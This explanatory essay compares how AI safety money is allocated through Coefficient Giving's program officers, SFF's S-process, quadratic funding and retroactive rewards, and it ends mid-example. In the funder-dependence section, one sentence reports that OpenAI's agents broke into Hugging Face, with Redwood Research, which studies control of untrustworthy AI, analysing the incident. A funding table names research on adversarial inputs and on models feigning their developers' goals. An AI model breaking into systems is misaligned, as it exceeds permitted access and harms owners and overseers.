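# Program officers, the S-process, quadratic funding and retroactive rewards as ways to allocate AI safety money

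## What problem must any way of allocating safety money solve?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. AI companies do some of this work, but much of the rest (academic research, independent testing, policy institutes, training courses) depends on donations, most of which come from a handful of large donors. Few of these donors pick projects one by one. Most adopt an allocation design, a rule that sets who decides, on what information, when and with whose money. Any such rule must deal with two problems. Ordinary buyers have little reason to pay for safety, and the donors who step in can seldom check the judgment of the people who spend for them.

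### Why buyers underpay for safety

Suppose a test for a dangerous flaw in AI models would cost $10 million to develop, anyone could use it once it was public, and ten companies would each gain $3 million from it. Together they would gain $30 million, but a company that paid for the test alone would lose $7 million, so none would do it. If they split the cost equally, at $1 million each, every company would come out $2 million ahead. But a company that expects the other nine to go ahead without it does better by keeping its $1 million and using the test anyway. If enough of them reason this way, nobody develops the test. Economists call benefiting without paying free riding, and they call something like the test a public good because one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude those who didn't pay.

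Let *V*ᵢ(*F*) be the value that person *i* gets when total funding is *F*. A payer who cares only about their own benefit stops giving when the next dollar brings them exactly a dollar, so *V*ᵢ′(*F*) = 1. The group does best if funding continues until the sum of everyone's *V*ᵢ′(*F*) equals 1. The gap between these two funding levels can be very large when many people benefit. If a million people would each gain a hundredth of a cent from the next dollar, that dollar is worth $100 to them as a group, but none of them has a selfish reason to give it.

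Philanthropists narrow the gap because they count benefits to other people, but they can still free ride on each other. Two funders who like the same project would each prefer the other to pay. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform of the same name with a rule for this case. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second funder covers the remaining $50,000. A funder could still pretend not to care about a project so that the other pays more. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that participants can game the system somewhat, but thinks that others would notice.

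### The donor's second problem

A donor with no time to study AI safety must rely on someone else's judgment, and good judgment is hard to tell from good salesmanship. A business owner who hires a bad manager eventually sees the effect in the accounts, but a donor to safety research can at first observe only how convincing an adviser sounds. Any result may take years, and if no catastrophe comes, nobody can say for certain which grant helped to prevent it.

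Habryka argues that applicants also have reason to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Many donors respond by handing evaluation to relatives or old friends, and their foundations often end up pursuing something other than what the donor wanted. Mowshowitz has served four times as a grant evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn. He expects the people now growing rich from AI company shares to make similar mistakes. By default, he thinks, they will favour safe choices that are easy to explain, let people with other interests take over their decisions, be taken in by predators, or leave the money unspent for years.

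Both writers have a stake in this diagnosis. Lightcone Commons charges donors a 3% platform fee, and its evaluators, including Mowshowitz, receive 2% of the money they direct. Neither writer gives a count of failed philanthropists, so the claim that most donors fail rests on the impressions of two experienced insiders, though the mechanism they describe is plausible.

Donors can save a lot of time by delegating. Habryka roughly estimates that a donor needs about 50 hours per round to choose projects directly, about 10 to choose among unfamiliar evaluators by reading their assessments and watching their debates, and two or three if the donor brings along a trusted evaluator. But in ten hours of essays and debates, a donor mostly learns which evaluators argue well. Track records would be better evidence if results came sooner.

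Even professionals disagree about how much skill grantmaking takes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) is a recruiting post from the foundation Coefficient Giving. In the comments, someone who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF said that SFF takes people on for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars on the common-sense view that a group seems good and short of money. The commenter argued that either this works, in which case grantmaking is easy and Coefficient should not be struggling to find staff, or the job is too hard for temporary evaluators, in which case SFF does harm and should stop. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that good groups can have funding gaps for mundane reasons, such as wanting a wider range of donors or waiting in Coefficient's queue. But the same grantmaker also knew of specific information that counted against some SFF grantees,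 which an outside donor reading SFF's list would not have, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen those grantees.

### Four designs

The most familiar approach is to employ program officers, who find, investigate and recommend grants in one field. They decide before the work begins, using applications, conversations and private information about past grantees. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, relies on program officers. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives budgets to "regrantors", individuals who can make grants on their own judgment. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) likens them to part-time program officers.

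The S-process (short for "simulation process") replaces the employee with a temporary panel of recommenders. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve showing how much they value each extra dollar of funding, and software turns these curves into grants. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, and so can trust some more than others. Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round, and Tallinn supplied all the money. Like the employee, recommenders decide before the work is done, based on applications and arguments with one another. A round takes six to eight months, according to SFF (2026). Lightcone Commons applies the same method to many donors at once and aims for a round every three months.

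Quadratic funding lets members of the public steer a sponsor's money by giving small sums to projects they like, which the sponsor tops up from a matching pool. The formula rewards the number of donors more than the size of their gifts, so a hundred people who give $1 each attract far more matching money than one person who gives $100. No expert has to read applications. The method relies on what donors know, and they back their choices with a little of their own money, though most of the payout may come from the sponsor. Rounds can support work already under way as well as plans. The sponsor no longer needs to trust an adviser, but does need to trust that no one is posing as several donors. Gitcoin, a platform that grew up around the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known user of the formula.

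Under retroactive funding, a funder pays for finished work according to how useful it proved, so the judges have to recognise success rather than predict it. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has rewarded software developers this way. Somebody still has to cover the costs in the meantime, which may be the workers themselves, an ordinary donor, or an investor. The investor buys an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit and to any later reward, and then has to predict whether the work will succeed, with their own money at risk.

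### Speculative research and defensive tools

How well a funding method works depends on what it funds. Speculative research has a small chance of a large benefit, few people can judge it, and its value may take years to show. One example is agent foundations, which tries to work out mathematically what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to keep them as it changes. A deployable defensive tool is software, hardware or a biological safeguard that people can use now and whose use others can observe. One example is SecureDNA, which checks orders for synthetic DNA against known dangerous sequences. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) funded both kinds of work in a single round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network and $1.5 million for SecureDNA.

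Many defensive tools fall under d/acc, a proposal by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. The "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", and "acc" stands for "acceleration".

The first feature that matters for allocation is how soon results show. A screening service can count the orders it checks from its first day, but other projects take years to show results. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Even this successful grant had little to show at the start. Coefficient picked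 the case because it succeeded, so it can't tell us how often such grants succeed.

An allocation method also has to find people who can judge the work. A company that sells DNA can tell whether SecureDNA flags the right orders without delaying the others, though nobody can observe the attacks it prevents. Only a few specialists can tell whether a theorem in agent foundations is progress, and both judges and applicants come from that group. Two of SFF's twelve recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was also an applicant. It received a recommendation of $1.6 million, nearly all of it from a part of the panel that included neither of them.

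Outcomes can also be very unequal. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving, to which Coefficient has given $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund treats the early gift as if it were a stake in a start-up and calculates that it grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of the whole regranting programme to date. This analogy is generous, because it measures success by how much a later funder gave, without estimating how far the work reduced any risk, and a single decision at Coefficient accounts for most of the gain. But if outcomes are anything like this unequal, a design that screens out one odd proposal can lose more than a design that wastes money on several failures. Tools probably differ less in value, since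 a second crate of respirators protects about as many people as the first.

Finally, a project can do harm. Research meant to make AI safer may make it more capable, and a biosecurity project may publish something that an attacker can use. One commenter on the Coefficient recruiting post said the foundation's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The risk is greater when a single enthusiast can get a project funded, as on Lightcone Commons, where Habryka gives participants no way to block another funder's grant. Retroactive rewards have a different weakness. They can't fall below zero, so people who seek them can gain from a success but aren't penalized for a disaster.

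### The size of the main funders

| Funder | Money in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Staff | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety) | $351M | 226 (estimate) | about $1.6M | 70 (estimate) | over $1B |
| SFF | $34.3M | 89 | about $390,000 | 8 (estimate) | $20M–40M |
| Manifund | $6M (estimate) | 234 (estimate) | about $26,000 | 1 (estimate) | $6M (estimate) |

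Coefficient Giving's money figures come from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical safety, security and field-building. An outside tally of its public grants is higher, at about $400 million, probably because it includes more programs. The count of 226 grants comes from public listings and is almost certainly too low. Coefficient reports more than 200 grants in technical safety alone, worth $157 million in total and averaging less than $800,000 each. If there were only 226 grants overall, the other $194 million would have gone out in fewer than 26 grants. The true average is therefore probably well below $1.6 million.

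SFF's total is the amount its process recommended. About $9.7 million of that was matching pledges, which recipients collect only if other donors also give. Some of the money went to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI at about $29 million and biosecurity at $2.5 million. The 2026 estimate includes $6–12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, leaving $14–28 million for the main round.

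The $6 million for Manifund is an outside estimate of all the money that passes through the platform. Manifund's own figures cover its AI safety regranting programme, where 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. It was seeking $2–5 million for the 2026 programme. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 regrants worth $5.1 million over the programme's life, or about $15,000 each.

The 2026 column could soon be out of date. In March Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, but in August alone Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The money could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of both Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within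 two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

The three funders moved similar sums per employee in 2025, roughly $5 million at Coefficient Giving, $4 million at SFF and $6 million at Manifund. SFF and Manifund need so few staff because they rely on the judgment of outsiders, twelve recommenders at SFF and thirteen regrantors at Manifund. Coefficient's own staff do most of that work, and it says staff time is the main thing that prevents it from doing more.

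## How do program officers at Coefficient Giving choose grants?

Coefficient Giving leans towards a people-based approach, in which the people in charge of the money pick someone whose judgment they trust and then mostly follow it. In a project-based approach, as Open Philanthropy describes it, program officers look for projects but the people in charge judge each one themselves. Coefficient Giving involves few people besides the program officer in a decision. It hopes this approach will let it back good work before there is evidence that would convince an outsider.

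### From an idea to a payment

Coefficient's staff find most grantees themselves, either by looking for projects or by hearing from others in the field about ones that need money. According to Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, program officers in the foundation's early years especially liked outstanding people who had a reasonable idea and too little money. If the people were strong enough, officers didn't worry much about whether the idea looked strong. They also liked proposals that filled a gap in the field, such as an institution that ought to exist but didn't. They asked whether anyone else would fund a project, and sometimes offered only part of the money to find out.

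According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the grant investigator, typically a program officer, usually talks to the potential grantee next and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If the colleague agrees the idea deserves more work, a full investigation begins. This early check keeps applicants from spending weeks on a proposal that senior staff would not support. The investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for a complex or multi-year commitment. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy estimated that applicants would spend only 2 to 10 hours.

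The investigator must then write a case for the grant. In Toner's time, it covered why the foundation should make the grant, who else might fund the project, what staff hoped it would achieve and what could go wrong. It also covered what the group could do with different amounts of money. An S-process recommender answers roughly the same question by drawing a curve. The investigator sends the case to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two. Sometimes they ask for changes, such as a narrower focus or money for another hire.

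After that, only legal and practical steps remain. The company that employs most of Coefficient's staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It recommends them to its own grantmaking arm or to a partner such as Good Ventures, which does the legal checks and makes the final decision. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leaders have approved have been paid, and most of the exceptions were grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for an American nonprofit or an individual, 50 days for an American university and 76 days for a foreign one. The typical times for each stage, counted from the start of the investigation, add up to two to four months for an American nonprofit and four to six months for a foreign university.

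In 2017 the foundation used what it called the 50/40/10 rule to limit how far a program officer could go against the views of senior staff. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% could go to grants that senior staff could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% was "discretionary" and had to meet neither standard, though basic checks were made that the grant would not endanger the foundation. An officer with $20 million could therefore put $2 million into projects that no senior colleague found convincing. Some senior program staff at Coefficient still have a small discretionary pool.

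In 2026 the foundation moved further in this direction. A typical AI safety or biosecurity grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and staff approved an initial $10 million for him 12 days after their first conversation. Fast decisions matter to people who are choosing between job offers or hiring a team, but they also leave fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. A 12-day decision leaves less time for the process Toner described, in which another staff member sometimes questioned the case intensively but could not veto it.

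After paying out a grant, Coefficient asks most grantees for formal reports only if the law requires them. The investigator usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form, though some small grants involve no check-ins. When a renewable grant nears its end, staff investigate again and look mainly at what the group has done since the last grant.

Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team has published the most detailed account of this stage, *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. Applicants for renewal submit a budget, their main accomplishments with evidence, and goals for the next two years. If the team decides not to renew, it often funds the group for one more year at the same level so that the group can adjust. The team also makes a few "experimental" grants of up to $300,000, for which applicants don't need to submit a budget and which can't be renewed. The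 AI teams may do some of this differently. Light reporting saves researchers' time, but it makes the foundation's view of a project depend heavily on what the grantee tells one officer.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, named this approach "hits-based giving" and explained the reasoning behind it. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes do most of the good in philanthropy, much as a few start-ups earn most of a venture capitalist's profit. A funder who believes this should accept grants that are more than 90% likely to fail, if success would do enough good. Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on crop yields, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, which by one historian's account had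 no other funder. These examples show that such successes happen, but they don't show how many similar grants failed.

Suppose a funder has $10 million. It can make ten safe grants of $1 million, each certain to do $2 million worth of good, or ten risky ones, each with a 10% chance of doing $30 million worth of good and a 90% chance of doing none. The safe grants do $20 million worth of good. The risky ones do $30 million on average, because on average one of the ten succeeds. But there is a 35% chance that all ten fail (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With fifty such grants, the chance that all fail drops to about half a percent, so a large funder can follow this strategy more comfortably than a small one.

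The result depends heavily on the 10% chance of success, which nobody can measure well in advance. If the true chance is 5%, the ten risky grants do only $15 million worth of good on average, and the funder should have chosen the safe ones. The funder could take a long time to notice, because exactly one success in twenty grants has a probability of 27% if the true rate is 10% and 38% if it is 5%, so that record would hardly help to tell the two rates apart. Even at a 10% success rate, a 2% chance of doing $100 million worth of damage would reduce each risky grant's expected value from $3 million to $1 million, half that of a safe grant. Karnofsky tells funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best.

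Karnofsky also argued that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence. Good evidence usually takes a lot of money and effort to produce, so a project that already has it has probably attracted other funders. Some work, such as research or attempts to influence policy, is also hard to test in a way that predicts success. Similarly, a funder who waits for experts to agree can't pay for the early work that might change their minds. Karnofsky would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with a grant, but he argued that where experts disagree, the funder should learn enough to take a side.

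Within a foundation, people with very different views can often agree on something reasonable and easy to defend, but Karnofsky doubted that they would often agree on something extraordinary. The best ideas may depend on years of context that an officer can't fully explain to a committee. Karnofsky preferred a world where individuals pursue what excites them and the better ideas gain support as their value becomes clear. That works well if the value is clear early, but in a field like agent foundations, an officer may have to renew a grant several times before anybody can tell whether the first one was a good idea.

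Karnofsky accepted that this approach makes a funder look overconfident and badly informed, and that the funder may in fact be both. The approach also tolerates close ties between staff and grantees, since the people whose judgment an officer values most are often friends. Coefficient Giving requires grant investigators to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict, but disclosure doesn't make a friend's project easier to judge. A foundation that doesn't treat thin evidence, expert doubt or friendship as a reason to stop has given up most of the usual safeguards, so it relies very heavily on having hired the right person.

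### Active and passive grantmaking

A program officer can wait for proposals or decide that a project should exist and look for someone to run it. Coefficient calls the second approach active grantmaking. Staff first work out what is missing and what an organisation would need to do to fill the gap. They then search for a suitable founder, persuade that person to take the money, and adapt the plan to the founder's strengths and views.

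The foundation's AI governance staff say they do active grantmaking because nobody sends them promising applications for most of the work they want done. The gaps they list include advice to governments in neglected countries, better tracking of AI incidents, tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour in real-world use, and technology for verifying international AI treaties. They also want software that makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Many of these are deployable defensive tools, so active grantmaking could matter at least as much for defence as for research.

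MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for fellowships on Coefficient's technical AI safety team, lists passive tasks such as processing incoming proposals and drafting parts of a future call for proposals, which can involve a long literature review and many conversations with outsiders. For active grantmaking, fellows assess how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, interview experts, and pitch the work to people who might do it. Two of the team's program officers, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, used to be AI safety researchers. That experience helps them judge technical work, but also makes them likely to know many of the applicants.

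Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar at the start, but Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks it can achieve more in the long run. In Coefficient's 2025 letter, he writes that many of the foundation's best grants were far above its usual standard, but only became possible after staff had recruited a founder or practically built the organisation. A funder that only compared the proposals it received would have missed these grants.

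Berger also warns that a funder can come to think it has all the answers and start to treat grantees almost like subcontractors. Someone who reviews applications can ask whether each one is good enough, and so can support people with quite different strategies, whereas an officer who designs a project and then recruits its leader has already chosen the strategy. If the officer is wrong, a capable founder may spend years on a bad idea, and may find it hard to say so to the person who pays the salaries.

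### The 2025 request for proposals

In early 2025, the foundation began its largest recent experiment with open applications. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited technical AI safety researchers to apply for roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, marked those that staff were especially eager to fund, and set a higher bar for a few.

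| Group | Areas | Favourites | Higher bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Finding inputs that make a model misbehave despite its training |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Testing when a model pretends to share its developers' goals |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour |
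| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New ways to align AI far more capable than people |

Open Philanthropy said that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and didn't present it as a ranking of what mattered most. The bias is relevant to speculative research, since both areas in the last group, conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new research agendas for superintelligence, faced a higher bar. The call welcomed some theory, including work on why models generalise well or badly. But an applicant with a strange new agenda had worse odds than one with a new experiment on existing models, even though the foundation is proud of backing strange ideas. Staff may have thought that most such agendas were bad, or known that they would struggle to pick out the good ones.

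Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks. If staff were interested, they asked for a fuller plan and a budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call would probably be enough, while larger grants needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. It planned to make most grants between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new organisation. Applications closed on 15 April, but the form stayed open until July for people whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Staff warned that replies would be slower then.

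The foundation's technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger says the request contributed to this increase and that the team changed its approval process to move faster. He doesn't separate grants made through the request from other grants, so it's unclear how much of the $111 million increase the request caused. The foundation doesn't appear to have published the number of applications, even though the request was partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate or tell whether money or good proposals ran short first.

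Coefficient Giving ran a similar call for AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026. It told applicants that being familiar with its general view of AI would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

### The call for founders

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving combined an open call with active grantmaking in *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Its starting point is the safety institutions that other industries already have. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and disease surveillance, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. People have only recently begun to build anything similar for AI. Besides the open call, Coefficient is using talent scouts, paying a bounty for referrals that lead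 to a successful founder, and contacting more people directly.

The grants are much larger than most of those in the 2025 request. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists grants of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to build one at scale. Founders whose early work goes well can ask for the next level after three months. They can propose their own ideas or choose from Coefficient's list.

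Promising candidates submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, though the strongest can go straight to the meeting. Coefficient aims to decide quickly afterward. It automatically filters out submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic AI risk or that its systems identify as written by AI, and it doesn't expect to answer everyone. This saves staff time, but rejected applicants may never learn whether their idea was bad or a filter made a mistake. The smallest grant is $200,000, up from $50,000 in the 2025 request, so the call is of little use to a lone theorist who needs a year's salary.

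### Dependence on one donor

The most basic objection to this design is that program officers, however expert, can spend only what a donor lets them spend. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion that the foundation has given away so far (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving. These included work on digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally) and on the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates.

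The effect on AI safety could be large because Coefficient is much bigger than other funders. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists about $554 million of AI safety giving in 2025, about 72% of it from Coefficient, though some money may be counted more than once. If most researchers expect to need Coefficient's support eventually, they have reason to choose topics that its staff like, even before they apply and even if no topic is forbidden.

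Coefficient's main reply is that it is finding other donors. In 2025 those donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient, more than twice as much as the year before, out of a total of over $1 billion. Donors can also keep some decisions for themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes a private donor who chooses AI safety grants one by one from the staff's recommendations. Other funders are growing too. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. Coefficient would supply roughly 56% of that, and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation would also supply large sums. Moskovitz has also put money into Lightcone Commons, where Coefficient's program officers don't make the decisions.

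More donors may not make funding more independent if they all got rich in the same way. Berger told Smith that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public and the new donors gave away 10% of their assets each year. Stan (2026) objects in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much those companies are worth. Anthropic has since gone public.

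In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the incident. A fall in AI share prices could shrink the budgets of groups like Redwood. Donors who hold the shares might also dislike findings that lower their price, although there is no evidence that any donor has interfered with Redwood's work.

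Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In October 2026, Coefficient also addressed a conflict of interest of its own. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies for charitable reasons, it now immediately donates any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it gains nothing if the companies become more valuable. The rule doesn't cover its donors' personal fortunes.

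### Few staff and growing grants

Coefficient's AI staff have to give away more money each year. If about 70 staff give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, that will be roughly $14 million each, nearly three times as much as in 2025. The simplest way to do this is to make larger grants, and Coefficient is doing so. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Program officers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. They also encourage strong grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries.

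There are good reasons to give a proven group more money, but limited staff time would favor doing so even without them. One renewal of $70 million needs far fewer conversations than a hundred grants of $700,000 to people nobody at the foundation has met. Small, odd projects lose out most, since even a quick investigation can take more staff time than such a project seems to justify. Berger recognizes this tension and expects some teams to expand existing grantees and others to try to create new ones. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down good proposals so that staff can concentrate on the most important ones.

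Simpler approval and more hiring should both help. But having one approver per grant makes the foundation depend even more on the quality of individual officers, and good officers are hard to hire when AI companies pay much better. Some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at a company, doing safety work they consider about as valuable as grantmaking. Berger says that Coefficient won't match such pay, though it is considering changes to make its own more competitive.

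### Reputation and private reasoning

A foundation with a public reputation may avoid projects that would embarrass it, even if they are good bets. Berger told Smith that "being weird is a cost", but also that philanthropy is the natural funder for causes with a strong ethical argument and little support from voters or markets. AI safety was such a cause when the foundation took it up. The foundation's association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, probably helped it see the issue early. The association has since made Coefficient a target for people in the industry who think safety fears are exaggerated. Berger admits the effective altruism label now has "a lot of baggage", though Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

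Outsiders can't easily tell how often caution stops a grant, because most of the reasoning is private. In its early years the foundation published fairly detailed explanations of its grants, including their risks. By March 2017 it no longer did this for every grant, and gave only basic information about most. Coefficient Giving still lists many grants publicly, but leaves some out where publication could put people at risk, for instance in a dangerous political setting.

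Karnofsky defended private reasoning by arguing that staff who have to justify every grant in public will favour grants that are easy to justify. An officer may also know things about a person that would be unkind or unsafe to print. Both points are fair, but secrecy causes problems for everybody else. Another donor who sees that Coefficient has not funded a group can't tell whether staff found a serious problem, ran out of time or never looked. Applicants can't correct mistakes in an assessment they haven't read.

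The donor may also not know that two officers thought a grant was a mistake, because staff settle most of their disagreements before they make a recommendation. Staff have a reason to appear united, since a donor who hears a lot of disagreement may start to make the decisions personally. The 50/40/10 rule partly addresses this problem because it let an officer fund some projects without first persuading everyone, but it did not require anyone to tell the donor about the dispute. In an S-process, by contrast, the recommenders' separate valuations are part of the calculation.

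### How good is the record?

Berger thinks that the foundation's early AI bets "aged really well", and there is some evidence for this. Its staff took the risks of AI seriously long before most philanthropists did, and some of their grantees became important. One grantee, Redwood, had a role in the Hugging Face investigation, which is good evidence that it had built skills that even an AI company needed. Berger also says that Redwood's kind of work clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, which is plausible, since government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff.

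All of these examples come from the funder, though, and a hits-based funder can always point to some hits. To judge the approach, we need to know how many hits there were, how big they were, how much the failures cost, and what harm they did. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed that someone try to find out, and offered $1,500 for the work. No outsider seems to have published a systematic assessment of the foundation's AI grants. A useful one would take a random sample of old grants and have people who didn't choose them judge what each achieved. It would also follow some of the applicants whom program officers turned down, because if they did just as well with other funding, the officers' judgment added little.

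## How does the S-process turn recommenders' judgments into grants?

In the S-process, each recommender directs a share of the money as if running a small foundation alone, and software keeps them from paying for the same thing twice. They may argue for months, but a project needs only one recommender who still strongly wants to fund it at the end. An unusual project therefore doesn't have to win over a majority, as it would in a committee that votes on grants.

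### Setting up a round

SFF's organisers and the funder, Jaan Tallinn, draw up a list of candidates and invite some of them to be recommenders. For a round in 2021, Tallinn looked for varied views and a mix of new and returning people, and made part of the choice at random. Three to six recommenders in a typical round have served before, according to a reply to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, an essay by a recommender in the 2026 round.

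The main round in 2026 had three tracks. The Main Track had six recommenders and an expected budget of $10–20 million. The two special tracks had three recommenders each and expected budgets of $2–4 million each. The Freedom Track focuses on ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track on ways to use AI to help people with little power. Applicants can flag their projects for either special track, but recommenders on any track can fund any eligible project, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

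Recommenders first look through the applications and declare conflicts of interest. The other recommenders vote on whether each conflict is serious enough to exclude the person from the decision. An excluded recommender can answer questions about the applicant but can't otherwise join the discussion or direct money to the applicant. The applicant loses one possible supporter, often a well-informed one, but any other recommender can still fund the project in full.

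Recommenders must at least skim every eligible application. In 2026 there were about 200, up from about 120 the year before, and SFF asked recommenders to form an opinion on at least 50. They scored each application from 0 to 4 by how much they wanted to investigate it, as one of them describes in *SFF is very suboptimal*. They could then claim applications for a closer look, so that they didn't all investigate the same ones.

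### Drawing the curves

SFF calls the curve that a recommender draws for each project a marginal value function. In the 2021 round, three numbers set the curve: the value of the first dollar, the last dollar that would be of any use, and how much the curve bent in between. If it doesn't bend, the value of the next dollar is

*v*(*x*) = *a*(1 − *x*/*L*)

where *x* is the money the project already has, *a* is the value of the first dollar and *L* is the last useful dollar. With *a* = 10 and *L* = $200,000, the next dollar is worth 10 at the start, 5 once the project has $100,000, and nothing at $200,000. A recommender can also make the curve bulge upwards, so that it stays near 10 for longer and then drops steeply. This suits a project with a clear budget and little use for anything more.

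The software doesn't allow a curve to rise, so a recommender can't record that a project's second $100,000 would do more good than its first, even if the team needs $200,000 before it can hire anyone. The 2021 round also included an imaginary organisation called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round. Recommenders drew a curve for it as they did for real projects, so a project had to look better than saving the money.

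Once the first curves are in, the software calculates the grants they would produce. Recommenders look at the result, argue and change their curves. They choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The software also shows which projects they disagree about most. Recommenders can keep revising their curves until the end of the last meeting.

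Tallinn's curves for the recommenders determine how much money each one directs. Suppose he values the first dollar directed by one recommender at 10 and by another at 8, and both curves fall in a straight line to zero at $2 million. If he has $1 million to give away, the first recommender would direct about $667,000 and the second about $333,000, because at that point another dollar through either of them is worth about 6.7. A fairly small difference in trust can therefore give one recommender twice the budget of another.

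The published budgets for the tracks don't bind Tallinn either. In 2025 the three Freedom Track recommenders directed $14 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million. Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts or make grants that no recommender proposed.

### Taking turns

The software allocates the money in steps of $1,000. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and then to the project where the next dollar is worth most according to that recommender's curves. The software then moves along the curves to account for the new funding and repeats the process until the money runs out.

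Suppose four recommenders have $50,000 each. One values the first dollar to project P at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling linearly to zero at $200,000. The other three see no value in P. All four value the first dollar to project Q at 6, with the value of each further dollar falling linearly to zero at $1 million.

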